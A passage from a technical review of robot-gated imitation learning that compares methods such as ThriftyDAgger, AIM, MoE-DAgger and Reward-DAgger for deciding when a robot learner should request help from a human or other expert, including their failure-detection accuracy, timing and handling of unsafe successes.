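| Pushing, two experts | 100% | 52% | 29% | 90% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 82% | 22% | 27% |

With two pushing experts, the variance gate missed 71 per cent of the failures. Lee and colleagues suspect that, as in the obstacle example, the diverging demonstrations produce high variance in the training data, which raises the threshold until the gate no longer reacts to unfamiliar states. That is plausible, but the two pushing tests differed in their quantiles and values of K as well as in the number of experts. In plugging, the variance gate flagged successes more often than failures, at 73 per cent and 22 per cent.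 The denoising loss did much better there but still missed about a third of the failures, and with two pushing experts it would have interrupted nearly half of the successful episodes.

The test counts a request made at any time in the episode, so it does not show whether help would have come soon enough. In one plugging episode shown by Lee and colleagues, the charger slipped after 9.1 seconds and the denoising loss promptly triggered a request, but the variance gate had made no request by the 25-second time limit. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) observes that robot-gated methods focus on whether the expert is needed and rarely examine the timing of the takeover as a separate factor.

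The choice of gate also affected how well the learner performed after training. With camera images as input and the same number of expert demonstrations, the final policy plugged in the charger in 84 per cent of attempts with the denoising-loss gate, 37 per cent with the variance gate and 49 per cent with behaviour cloning. The variance gate's result shows that a poor gate can be worse than none. On a real arm, the learner trained with the denoising-loss gate put bread into a toaster in 95 per cent of 20 attempts, against 80 per cent for behaviour cloning. Lee and colleagues did not run the variance gate on the real arm, so they compared the two measures of doubt only in simulation. The denoising loss has since become a baseline for other gates, such as the one in *Reward-DAgger* (2026), which monitors a learned estimate of task progress.

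### Disagreement between sampled sequences

Wong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *WISER-RL*, return to comparing sampled actions, with a score that limits how much one large difference can count. At each decision the diffusion policy draws N = 8 candidate sequences X₁ to X₈, each 16 steps long. The disagreement is

U = 1 − [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σ exp(−‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖² / 2h²)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different candidates, and h, set to 2, determines how far apart two sequences must be to count as different. Identical candidates give a score of 0, and candidates that are all far apart give a score close to 1. To ignore brief spikes, the gate uses a running average that keeps 75 per cent of its old value at each decision and takes 25 per cent from the new score. When the average first exceeds the threshold, a general-purpose GPT model takes over for the rest of the episode. The fallback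 here is neither a human nor a controller built for the task.

Wong and colleagues note that the score, U, rises both with the spread around one route and with the separation between routes, so a high score does not always mean that the learner lacks data. Two clean routes alone would not trigger the gate, however. If the candidates on each route are nearly identical and the routes are far apart, U equals the share of candidate pairs that fall on different routes. With eight candidates and two routes, this is at most 16 out of 28, or 0.57, while the threshold starts at 0.6 and rises to 0.8 over the training rounds. Three clean routes can give 0.75, so the gate can stop a capable learner that has several good options.

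The tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Wong and colleagues replayed episodes that the policies had completed or failed without help, and scored each episode by its highest running average. The area under the curve (AUC) for detecting failure ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 across four groups of tasks. An AUC of 0.79 means that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one 79 per cent of the time.

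The peak shows whether the gate would have fired, but not whether it would have fired before the mistake. Using the peak may also inflate the score, because an episode ends when the robot succeeds, so failed episodes tend to last longer and have more chances to reach a high peak. Wong and colleagues report that in early training rounds the gate began to flag failures around step 50, and that it also flagged some episodes in which the robot hesitated but later succeeded.

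Across six LIBERO tasks, the policy succeeded unaided in 195 of 300 attempts after the initial imitation stage and in 248 after the rounds with takeovers. That gain includes the effect of an additional stage of reinforcement learning on the stored episodes. On a real arm, the policy stacked blocks in 15 of 20 attempts, against 12 for a method that practised without takeovers and started from 20 human demonstrations instead of one. Neither comparison includes takeovers at random moments, so the results are stronger evidence for having a competent fallback than for using this particular measure to decide when it takes over.

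Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, try to measure the lack of data by itself. Their policies use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network outputs a velocity that carries random noise towards an action sequence. They fine-tune two copies of one large policy on the same data in different random orders. While copy i generates an action, they evaluate both copies' velocities v at the same intermediate points x and average

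[s / (1 − s)] · ‖vᵢ(x) − vⱼ(x)‖²

over the steps, with s running from 0 at pure noise towards 1 at the finished action, and over both orders of the pair and several starting noises. If both copies have learned both routes around the obstacle, their velocities agree at every point and the score is near zero, whichever side each copy would have chosen. The formula comes from a proof that this weighted difference, integrated over all the steps, equals a standard measure of distance between the two action distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

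Römer and colleagues used the score to monitor finished policies and to choose which demonstrations to collect, rather than to gate a learner during training. As a failure detector, it had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failed and successful episodes it classified correctly) of 72 per cent, 8 points above the next best method. It correctly classified 81 per cent of successful episodes. If both figures cover the same episodes, it caught only about 63 per cent of the failures. On the real robot, running the second copy added 89 milliseconds to each decision. Using four copies there raised balanced accuracy from 73 to 78 per cent but took an extra 251 milliseconds.

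### Uncertainty about the phase of a task: MoE-DAgger

Manipulation often proceeds in phases, and a learner can be unsure which phase it is in. Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-DAgger*, base a gate on this. Their learner has five output networks, or heads, one each for approaching a cube, aligning with it, pushing, withdrawing and returning home. A *router* gives each head k a weight pₖ, and the robot executes the weighted average of their actions. The doubt is the entropy of the K = 5 weights, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

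H = −(1 / log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ

H is 0 when one head has all the weight and 1 when all five share it equally. However, H also rises whenever the robot passes normally from one phase to the next. Heo and colleagues give an example in which two heads have a weight of 0.475 each and the other three share the rest. H is 0.567 whether the two heads are approaching and aligning, which is an ordinary transition, or approaching and returning home, which makes no sense.

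The gate therefore uses the known order of the phases. It ignores high entropy while the router is shifting weight from the current phase to the next. It calls for a human if high entropy persists outside such a transition, if a transition lasts longer than 1.5 seconds, or if the router keeps favouring an earlier phase.

Heo and colleagues tested this on a real arm that pushed cubes on a lower and an upper shelf. Each method started from the same 30 demonstrations per task and collected about two minutes of human corrections per task. After retraining, the learner made 50 attempts at each task on its own:

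| Gate used to collect corrections | Success, lower shelf | Success, upper shelf | Collisions, lower / upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original demonstrations only) | 52% | 48% | 12% / 18% |
| Router entropy without phase order | 62% | 52% | 14% / 16% |
| Variance across three networks | 84% | 68% | 0% / 2% |
| Router entropy with phase order | 84% | 78% | 0% / 0% |

The phase order clearly helps the entropy measure. Its advantage over the older ensemble method is five more successes in 50 on one shelf and none on the other, which could easily be chance. Pushing a cube along a shelf may allow too few routes to cause problems for an ensemble. The collision figures are for the trained learner working alone, so they do not measure how well the gate protected the robot during training.

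Unusually, the study also examined timing. Heo and colleagues replayed the gates on 50 recorded attempts per task in which nobody had intervened, and adjusted each gate to request help in 15 of them. They then counted how many first requests fell in a failed attempt and within a predefined window for that type of failure. For a collision, for example, the request had to come no later than the impact. The phase-aware gate met both conditions in 83 per cent of cases, the ensemble in 63 per cent, and plain entropy in 3 per cent. Plain entropy did so badly because it tended to fire at the first ordinary transition, long before anything went wrong. Heo and colleagues point out that a request inside the window does not prove that a human could still have saved the attempt. Their gate also depends on manual phase labels and a fixed order of phases, which many tasks lack.

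### Doubt after the fact: VR-DAgger

If the learner practises in a simulator, it can fail at no cost, and doubt can help a human decide which moments to correct afterwards. Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues (2026), in *VR-DAgger*, let a diffusion policy run without supervision and process only the failed episodes. They make ten passes with dropout at every time step t and average the variance over the D dimensions of the action:

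uₜ = (1/D) Σ Varᵢ[aₜ,d⁽ⁱ⁾]

where i numbers the passes and d the dimensions. The software cuts a two-second clip around each of the three highest peaks. A person in a virtual reality headset watches the clips, picks the one most in need of correction, and takes over the simulated robot hand from that moment. If the ten passes also start from different noise, two valid routes will raise the score here as well. But a misplaced peak costs the person only two seconds of viewing, whereas in a live gate it would interrupt the robot.

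Zurbrügg and colleagues tested the method in simulation on placing a pan, opening a drawer and turning a valve. With 50 demonstrations and 100 corrections, the policy placed the pan in 72 per cent of attempts, compared with 67 per cent when the person had watched whole episodes to find the mistakes, and 50 per cent for behaviour cloning on 150 demonstrations. When the starting positions varied more, watching whole episodes gave higher success rates for the drawer (92 against 86 per cent) and the valve (98 against 92). Each pan correction took 12.5 seconds with the clips and 20.5 without them, and the savings on the other two tasks were similar. Short clips cut at random from the same failed episodes would also save time, but Zurbrügg and colleagues did not compare theirs with such clips.

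## From driving to manipulation: predicting task failure

A gate that compares a learner's steering with an expert's only has to subtract one angle from another, but a robot arm's action has several parts in different units. In one of the simulated tasks that Hoque and colleagues used to test ThriftyDAgger, each action has five numbers: three for moving the gripper through space, one for turning it, and one for opening or closing it. To measure the difference between two such actions as a single number, a gate has to combine differences in metres with differences in radians.

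### Metres, radians and a gripper command

Suppose the learner's gripper is 0.02 metres from where the expert would put it and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from the expert's angle. The squared position error is 0.0004 and the squared rotation error is 0.04, a hundred times as large. Rotation therefore makes up 99 per cent of the deviation, although two centimetres can be enough for the fingers to miss a small object. If the gripper command is −1 for open and 1 for closed, a wrong command adds a squared error of 4, about 100 times the other two combined.

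For a robot arm whose position is in metres and rotation in radians, SafeDAgger's driving threshold of 0.0025 would allow a position error of five centimetres but not a rotation error of three degrees. If position is in millimetres instead, an error of only two centimetres squares to 400, and the rotation error hardly affects the total. The choice of units therefore affects whether a state is labelled safe or unsafe. ThriftyDAgger's measure of doubt has the same problem. It computes the variance across its networks for each component of the action and averages the results, so a component with a large numerical range dominates unless the designer rescales it.

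The usual remedy is to divide each error by a tolerance cᵢ before squaring:

d = Σ (Δᵢ / cᵢ)²

With tolerances of 0.01 metres and 0.1 radians, the two errors above add 4 each. This solves the problem of units, but no fixed set of tolerances suits a whole task. An error of two centimetres is harmless while a gripper crosses empty space but ruins the grasp when the gripper closes around a ring. For this reason, Hoque and colleagues argue that deviation is often a flawed measure of risk, even when a gate predicts it perfectly. The permissible error also varies in driving, as Menda and colleagues pointed out with their narrow road, but an arm goes from free movement to contact and back within seconds, in every episode.

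Doubt does not identify the moments that need precision either, because every demonstration passes through these bottlenecks. A designer could set different tolerances for different states, but would first need to know in which states a small error makes the task fail. ThriftyDAgger is designed to learn directly which states these are.

### ThriftyDAgger: the chance of reaching the goal

ThriftyDAgger needs a way to detect success, a function 1_G(s) that is 1 if state s is in the set of goal states and 0 otherwise. From this it learns a *value function* Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted chance that the robot reaches the goal if it takes action a in state s and the learner then carries on alone:

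Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[ Σ γᵏ 1_G(sₜ₊ₖ) ]

The sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. The discount γ makes a later success count slightly less. Hoque and colleagues set γ to 0.9999, so a success at the end of a 175-step episode still counts 0.98, and Q is almost a plain probability. Task risk is

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Nobody can measure Q directly, so a neural network learns it from recorded steps. For each step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, training moves Q(sₜ, aₜ) towards the target

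y = 1_G(sₜ) + (1 − 1_G(sₜ)) · γ · Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁))

by minimising ½(Q(sₜ, aₜ) − y)². In a goal state, the target is 1. In any other state, it is the discounted value of the next state, where π(sₜ₊₁) is the learner's action. If the network gives the learner a 60 per cent chance with the ring just above its peg, the step that led there gets a target of 0.6 × 0.9999, the step before that gets slightly less, and so on back to the start. The target uses the learner's next action even if a human was in control when the step was recorded. A skilful demonstration therefore does not by itself make a state look easy.

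The gate hands control to the human if doubt exceeds one threshold or task risk exceeds another. Hoque and colleagues call doubt "novelty" and set both thresholds from a target rate of requests to the human, here 1 per cent of time steps. The risk condition matters only in familiar states, because doubt already stops the learner in unfamiliar ones. The value network has no data on unfamiliar states, so its estimates there mean little. Hoque and colleagues add that the estimate need not be precise, because it only has to separate risky states from the rest.

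The value network also needs examples of the learner failing. To supply them, the learner ran ten episodes by itself after every 2,000 steps of training in the simulated tasks, and five after every 500 steps on a real robot. The gate can't protect the robot in these episodes, because their purpose is to show what happens when nobody takes over.

### Threading a ring over a peg

The main test was a simulated task in which an arm picks up a ring and threads it over an upright cylinder. The task has two bottlenecks, the grasp and the placement. Every method began with 30 human demonstrations except behaviour cloning, which had 45. The interactive methods then trained for 10,000 steps, with a human at a keyboard as the fallback. LazyDAgger is a variant of SafeDAgger that makes takeovers longer and less frequent. In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to take over.

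| Method | Success alone after training | Success with takeovers after training | Successful episodes during training | Human actions in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24/100 | – | – | 4,004 |
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 48/73 | 4,227 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 37/67 | 3,683 |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 20/20 | 83/83 | 4,392 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49/100 | 12/20 | 62/80 | 5,242 |
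| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49/100 | 18/20 | 72/81 | 3,623 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 76/86 | 6,840 |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best learner, and removing either condition reduced successes by 24 in 100. Hoque and colleagues conclude that its requests are as informative as the moments a knowledgeable human would choose. But its takeovers also last longer, so its learner had 56 per cent more human actions to train on than HG-DAgger's. The amount of data can't fully explain the result, because the version without novelty also had more human data than HG-DAgger but did worse. Still, comparing them with equal amounts of human data would have been fairer, and HG-DAgger might have closed some of the gap.

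SafeDAgger's poor result is also weaker evidence against the method than it looks. Hoque and colleagues tuned LazyDAgger's thresholds but did not tune SafeDAgger's for the arm. They used a deviation threshold of 0.008, which they attribute to Zhang and Cho, and nothing suggests that a threshold chosen for steering should suit an action with five components. It marked about 20 per cent of states unsafe, much as in the racing simulator, but led to 3.9 takeovers per successful training episode, against 0.9 for ThriftyDAgger.

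For safety, the training episodes matter more than the final success rate. All 83 episodes succeeded with the human deciding when to take over, but 10 of 86 failed with ThriftyDAgger's gate, although the human was available throughout. The simulator paused until the human pressed a key, so slow reactions cannot explain the failures. Some may have run out of time, but either the gate let the learner act for too long or the human could not rescue the attempt within the time limit.

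HG-DAgger did slightly better than ThriftyDAgger on a second simulated task, stacking one cube on another. Its learner succeeded in 56 of 100 attempts, against 52 for ThriftyDAgger's, and 124 of its 125 training episodes succeeded, against 111 of 120. Without the novelty condition, ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded in only 8 of 100 attempts. This result fits the argument for using task risk only in familiar states, because a value network can be badly wrong on states unlike its training data.

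### Three robots and a surgical arm

The case for ThriftyDAgger is stronger when one person supervises several robots. Ten participants each supervised three simulated arms on the ring task. Under the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. Under HG-DAgger, they gave up the game to watch all three robots at once. ThriftyDAgger completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for both LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger and 3.0 for SafeDAgger. Participants also matched 33 pairs of cards under ThriftyDAgger, 21 under LazyDAgger and 18 under SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger interrupted them 22 times per session, and they complained that it kept requesting help in very similar states. HG-DAgger did worse than ThriftyDAgger here even though a human watching a single arm made no mistakes on the ring task.

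Hoque and colleagues also trained a da Vinci surgical robot to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. Behaviour cloning on 25 demonstrations succeeded in none of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger in 10, and ThriftyDAgger in 12. The difference between 10 and 12 could easily be due to chance. ThriftyDAgger's improvement over behaviour cloning is more impressive because it added only 347 human actions to the 1,381 in the demonstrations, but Hoque and colleagues did not test behaviour cloning with 347 extra demonstrated actions. When a human could take over after training, HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger both succeeded in all 15 attempts.

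These experiments measured success and human effort, not damage. On the surgical robot, a separate software rule prevented collisions with the pegs. If an action would have taken the gripper within one centimetre of a peg, the software moved the target to the edge of that one-centimetre circle, so the robot would have stayed clear of the pegs regardless of which learned gate it used, or whether it had one.

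### AIM: predicting when someone would take over

Estimating task risk requires a goal detector and a record of failures. AIM, the gate in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, instead predicts whether a human watching the learner would take over. It learns a function Q(s, a), unrelated to reaching a goal, that should be close to +1 if the action would prompt a takeover and close to −1 otherwise.

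The labels come from states in which the expert has acted. The expert's own action a* gets −1. The current learner's action a in the same state gets +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a tolerance ε, and no label otherwise. The training loss is

E[(Q(s, a*) + 1)²] + E[f · (Q(s, a) − 1)²]

where f is 1 if ‖a − a*‖² > ε and 0 if not. The labels change as the learner changes, so once it matches the expert in a state, the +1 there disappears. Until then the label stays, even where a doubt gate would let the learner repeat a mistake on which its networks agree.

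So far this resembles SafeDAgger's classifier. The main addition is a second loss that spreads the prediction to earlier states:

E[(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all possible next actions a′. With γ at 0.99, a value of +1 becomes 0.99 one step earlier, about 0.90 ten steps earlier and 0.61 fifty steps earlier. This lets the gate call the expert before the learner reaches the state where it goes wrong. It also works on the learner's own driving, where there are no expert labels. Because the maximum covers every next action, Q can also rise before states where the only bad action is one the learner would never choose. This makes the gate more cautious but causes some false stops.

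The spreading makes a large difference in practice. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, AIM's trained learner succeeded in 82 per cent of test drives with both losses and in 57 per cent without the second. With the same budget of 2,000 steps involving the expert, ThriftyDAgger reached 58 per cent, EnsembleDAgger 60 and HG-DAgger 61. The expert succeeded in 84 per cent. For human-gated methods, the budget includes steps when the expert only watches, so HG-DAgger's learner received only about 900 expert actions, against 1,900 for AIM's. That is a reasonable way to count a person's time, but the comparison with HG-DAgger therefore does not isolate the quality of the requests. In MiniGrid, a maze of rooms and doors on a grid, AIM reached 63 per cent and ThriftyDAgger 42.

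A gate based on the learner's uncertainty can miss a hazard. In one recorded drive, the car in front of an inexperienced learner suddenly turned right. AIM's prediction rose above its threshold, but the variance across networks stayed below its threshold, so EnsembleDAgger's rule would have left the learner in control. In another drive, the variance triggered a request while a more proficient learner was handling a bend correctly. Both drives were hand-picked, so they don't show how often either error occurs.

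The experts in AIM's experiments were neural networks, not people. They were trained by trial and error, and the driving expert practiced for 20 million steps. Even in the two opening runs, where the gate learns from takeovers that the expert initiates, the expert took over whenever the learner's action differed from its own by more than the tolerance, which is exactly the rule that AIM's labels assume. The experiments therefore show that the gate can reproduce a rule its designers wrote down, but they don't test whether people follow that rule.

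Evidence from real people suggests that they don't, at least in manipulation. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight participants supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, about 200,000 steps in all. To score each moment, they trained a separate reference policy with its own estimate V* of how promising a state is. The learner's actions were about as good, relative to the best available action, at the moments when people took over as at other times. What set the takeovers apart was that V* had stopped rising or had begun to fall. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore model a human supervisor as likely to take over when

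V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ

that is, when the robot has made too little progress over the last k steps. They ranked six learning methods by how well each did with real people, then repeated the ranking with simulated supervisors. Supervisors that followed the progress rule produced the same order as real people, and those that reacted to single bad actions agreed with it less well. Six methods and eight people are a small sample, and Teegavarapu and colleagues chose k and δ to fit human data. A person in a car may also react faster to one dangerous swerve than a person watching an arm fumble.

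The finding undermines AIM's claim to recover human judgement, but it does not show that gates should match human timing. People may take over when progress stalls because they notice trouble late, and a gate that copied them exactly would also intervene late.

AIM's safety measure is also indirect. It defines a state as safety-critical if the expert brakes suddenly or turns sharply there, and measures the share of these states in which the learner's action differs from the expert's. AIM reduced this share faster than ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger did. But an expert may also turn sharply at an ordinary junction, and the training statistics do not include collisions. The trained learner had a lower safety cost on its test drives, but this does not show how well the gate protected the car during training.

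### Reward-DAgger: requesting help when progress stops

*Reward-DAgger*, a gate from October 2026, works much like the supervisors that Teegavarapu and colleagues observed. It uses a general-purpose *reward model*, a large network already trained on many robot tasks. From the camera video and a written instruction, the model estimates how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate doesn't need the expert's action or access to the learner's network. It also stays fixed while the learner changes, whereas ThriftyDAgger and AIM have to keep retraining their gates.

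Two patterns in the progress estimate trigger a request. Both depend on *Spearman correlation*, which measures how consistently a series rises or falls. It is 1 if every value is higher than the one before, −1 if every value is lower, and near 0 if there is no trend.

- A drop: over the last 75 steps the correlation is below −0.9, and progress is at least 0.05 below its highest point in that window. The robot may have let go of an object, for example.
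- A plateau: over the last 225 steps the correlation is below 0. The robot may be missing the same grasp again and again.

The drop needs a minimum size because Spearman correlation ignores how large the changes are. Progress estimates of 0.500, 0.499 and 0.498 give a correlation of −1, just as a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 does.

The tests used long tasks from LIBERO. On each of four tasks, the gate's highest accuracy, averaged over failures and successes, was at least 96 per cent. None of the five other gates, which included ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger, did as well on all four. Higher accuracy meant slower detection. To reach 95 per cent, the gate needed on average between 30 and 45 per cent of the maximum episode length before it fired in a failed episode. Episodes last up to 40 seconds, so that is 12 to 18 seconds. To reach 80 per cent, it needed 7 to 9 seconds.

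Those times are measured from the start of the episode, because labelling exactly when each failure began would have been difficult. They therefore don't show how long the robot had been failing before the gate fired, but the window lengths give some idea. At 20 steps a second, 75 steps last almost four seconds and 225 steps last more than eleven, and neither condition can fire until its window is full. The robot could break something in its first three seconds, before any request was possible.

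### Carrying the settings to a new task

A gate with fixed settings is useful only if those settings work on tasks they were not tuned on. Settings tuned on one LIBERO task did not transfer reliably to three others. They lost between 1.6 and 7.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, depending on how strictly the tuning favoured accuracy. In the worst case, the gate took 53 per cent longer to fire than an equally accurate gate tuned on the new task. Settings tuned on three tasks together did much better on the fourth, with no average loss of accuracy and a 7 per cent longer delay. But settings from one set of three tasks lost 11 points on a further task. Settings tuned on all four tasks lost 1.3 points on one new task and gained slightly on another.

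The settings from all four simulated tasks then went unchanged to a real arm with a large pretrained policy as the learner and human operators as experts. After two rounds of corrections, the learner made 20 attempts at each task alone:

| Task | Before corrections | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
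| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

In total, Reward-DAgger succeeded in 51 of 80 attempts, Diff-DAgger in 44 and ThriftyDAgger in 42, compared with 39 before any corrections. With so few attempts, Reward-DAgger's lead over the other gates is suggestive at best. The more convincing result is that its gate worked on a real arm without retuning. It also rarely interrupted runs that were going well, while the other two gates often did, especially in the early rounds.

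The reward model had an advantage on three of the four tasks, all except emptying the basket, because its training data included the same task or a very similar one. Swapping in a different reward model reduced the final success rate from 80 to 70 per cent for the blocks and from 40 to 25 per cent for the marker. The gate may need no tuning of its own, but how well it works depends on a large network that somebody else trained.

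The Reward-DAgger paper states that the method reacts to failures without anticipating them, so it does not suit high-risk settings or failures that are hard to undo. In the real-arm tests, a person judged whether an expert could still have rescued the task from each state in which the gate fired. This tests timing better than checking only whether the gate fired, but it still concerns saving the task. If a cup slips from the gripper and breaks, that counts as a loss of progress, and by the time the gate requests help, the expert can only help with the rest of the task.

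### Failing the task and doing harm

ThriftyDAgger and Reward-DAgger use task failure as a substitute for danger. But a robot can fail harmlessly, by missing a grasp until time runs out, or succeed while breaking things. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm that has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle is standing on the can. The arm lifts the can, the bottle falls, and the can reaches the plate, so the software records a success. Luo and colleagues call this outcome "unsafe success". They built 97 simulated tasks, each with a safe and an unsafe way to reach the goal.

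ThriftyDAgger's value function would estimate a task risk near zero for moving the coffee can if the learner reliably got it to the plate. A progress estimate might dip when the bottle fell, but the instruction doesn't mention the bottle. AIM could do better if its expert always moved the bottle first. The learner's lift would then differ from the expert's action, and AIM could warn based on that difference, though not on the bottle falling.

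*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best figures on how often task failure and unsafe behaviour occur together. It ran fully trained policies that follow written instructions on existing simulated tasks, and checked each episode against limits on contact force, tilt, joint torque and the movement of nearby objects. Across 18,000 episodes, 58 per cent of the failures broke at least one limit, against 22 per cent of the successes, so task risk has some value as a warning of unsafe behaviour.

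But successes far outnumbered failures, at roughly 15,000 to 3,000, and 3,324 of the successes were unsafe, about two thirds of all unsafe episodes. A gate that predicted task failure perfectly, and took over in time to prevent any harm in the failed episodes, would have missed all 3,324. Around four in ten of its takeovers would have come in episodes that broke no limit.

Those proportions depend on how good the learner is. If a half-trained learner succeeds in half of its attempts, and the rates of 58 and 22 per cent still hold, failures account for 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes, so a perfect failure predictor would catch most of them. As failures become rarer during training, successful episodes account for a larger share of the remaining harm. A gate based on task failure would also hand over less and less often, even if the learner had not become gentler.

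A run can break a limit without causing damage, and some of the limits are strict. Pushing a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a limit, so a gate with these limits would never let the learner finish that task without interruption. The simulator also only approximates contact forces. However, about 40 per cent of the unsafe successes on LIBERO tasks were severe, meaning that the arm hit itself or a violation reached the study's upper threshold, usually twice the limit. In a small trial on a real arm, people who watched the videos judged 4 of the 26 successful runs unsafe.

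*PACT* (2026) likewise reports a safe rate separately from the success rate, and counts an episode as unsafe if the gripper pokes an object or an object falls or topples. Neither rate is enough by itself. Luo and colleagues warn that a policy can have a low violation rate because it rarely moves, or because it fails before it gets to the dangerous part.

Harm also happens too fast for a gate that waits for evidence. Fan and colleagues found that in LIBERO episodes with excessive force, the longest spike typically lasted a single control step, with little build-up beforehand, while Reward-DAgger's shorter window covers 75 steps. Tilted or displaced objects stay that way for longer, typically 24 to 57 steps, which gives a monitor more time to detect them, but the drink may already have spilled by then.

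Despite this objection, task failure is still a reasonable quantity for deciding when to teach. A learner stuck against the side of a peg needs a demonstration even if it is doing no damage, and both gates were designed to make good use of a human's time. But the objection does mean that a high success rate doesn't show the gate kept the robot safe. Hoque and colleagues' surgical robot used a learned gate to request help and separate fixed circles to keep the gripper off the pegs. ThriftyDAgger's value function could in principle predict harm too, if a detector for broken limits replaced the goal detector. Its training data would then have to include cases where the robot broke a limit, while the original version needs only successes and harmless failures.

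## What the gate sees: the choice of feature space

A gate can't stop a robot arm from tipping a bottle off a coffee can unless the gate's input contains information about the bottle. A camera image holds far more numbers than a gate can usefully compare, so the designer usually converts each observation into a shorter list of numbers, the *feature vector*. The *feature space* is the set of all such vectors, and the gate measures novelty, uncertainty or risk within it. If the conversion discards the information about the bottle, adjusting the gate's threshold can't recover it.

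### Measurements, pixels and activations

The most direct input is a list of physical measurements. In their HG-DAgger driving experiments, Kelly and colleagues described each state with seven numbers: the car's distance from the median, its heading, its speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distance to the nearest car ahead in each of two lanes. They computed the learner's doubt from these numbers. Each has a physical meaning, so an engineer can find out why doubt is high.

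Computing these seven numbers requires better sensors. The test car carried a laser scanner and a high-precision positioning system, but the obstacle cars existed only in simulation, so the experiment left out the errors a real car makes in measuring the distance to another vehicle. The list also omits whatever its designers didn't think of. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb or a car coming up from behind changes none of the seven numbers. Kelly and colleagues conclude that doubt computed this way is a meaningful measure of risk, but they did not compare it with doubt computed from camera images.

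A raw image omits much less. A SafeDAgger camera frame of 160 by 72 pixels in three colours contains 34,560 numbers. A passing cloud changes nearly all of them, while a distant cyclist changes a few dozen, so the distance between two raw images mostly reflects light and background. A network can learn to ignore the light, but only from many labelled images, and a gate has few early in training.

Many gates therefore take their features from the *activations*, or intermediate numbers, of a network that already processes images. SafeDAgger's classifier receives the activations of the learner's fifth and last convolutional layer and adds only a few small layers of its own. Zhang and Cho argue that these layers can be enough because the boundary between safe and unsafe may be simpler than the relation between image and steering angle. The classifier might only have to tell a crowded road from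 an empty one. The activations require no extra computation, since the learner already computes them to steer.

In manipulation, the learner is now often a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers build it on a model already trained on huge numbers of images and texts, so its features can reflect objects that never appear in the robot's demonstrations. *SAFE* (2025) reports that its failure detector, which uses such features, adds less than a millisecond of computing time per decision. A gate based on disagreement must sample several actions, and sampling ten instead of one slowed the two VLAs tested by factors of 1.5 and 2.2. A gate can also run a separate pretrained network, as Reward-DAgger does with its reward model. It then depends less on the learner, but running a second large network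 adds computation.

### Features that leave out the hazard

The vector h(o) contains the features of an observation o. Two images, o₁ and o₂, might differ only in that o₂ shows a child standing beside the road. If h(o₁) = h(o₂), every gate that takes h(o) as its input gives the same output for both, and training the gate on more data cannot change this.

Imitation makes this kind of loss likely. Training adjusts the learner's network to reproduce the expert's actions, so the network needs to preserve only the information that helps with that. If the expert drove past every child on the verge without changing course, the learner can fit the recordings perfectly without representing children. The risk is probably greatest in layers close to the output. *SAFE* uses only the last layer and leaves combining several layers to future work.

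SafeDAgger has some protection against this, though it was apparently unintended. During training, its learner also had to predict ten facts about the road, including whether there was a car ahead in each lane, how far away it was, and where the learner's own car was in its lane. The classifier never receives these facts, but the layer that feeds it has to encode them for the predictions to succeed. Zhang and Cho added these predictions to improve the driving, and they report that a network trained with them easily outperformed one trained without them. They did not test whether the gate improved too. The ten facts don't include pedestrians, so this protection doesn't extend to them.

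Losing information can also be an advantage. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, look for anomalies in the policy's own features because they expect these to indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw image. If the policy's features don't register the colour of the table, a new tablecloth won't trigger the gate. But the same training can also produce features that don't register a child in the scene, if the child's presence didn't affect what the expert did.

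### Retraining moves the features

A gate used during training can't rely on a fixed network, as a monitor for a finished policy can, because each round of training changes the learner's activations. If retraining doubles every activation in one layer and halves the weights that the next layer applies to them, the learner acts exactly as before. But all distances in that feature space have doubled, so a gate with its old threshold now blocks states that it used to permit. Real retraining changes the features less uniformly. A version of this problem arose in the *SAFE* experiments, where two copies of the same VLA design, trained separately for two robots, had different feature spaces, so each needed its own detector.

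The remedy is to rebuild the gate after each round, and how hard that is depends on the labels. It is easy for SafeDAgger, which can relabel its stored frames. It is also easy for a gate that needs only successful demonstrations, because they can be run through the new network.

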